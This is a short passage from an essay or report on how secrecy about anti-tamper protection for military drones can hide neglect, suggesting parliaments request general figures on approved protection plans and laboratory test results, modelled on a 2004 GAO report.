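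The same secrecy can hide neglect. An outsider cannot tell a well-protected drone from one whose protection plan nobody carried out. The absence of reported successful attacks proves little, because both the attacker and the owner would keep them quiet. Allies who buy the drone may face the same problem unless the seller shares its test results.

GAO's 2004 report showed that some public oversight is possible, because it described problems in protecting American weapons without explaining how any particular measure worked. Parliaments could ask for similarly general figures, such as how many drone programmes have an approved protection plan, how many have had their hardware attacked in laboratory tests and how many failed those tests.
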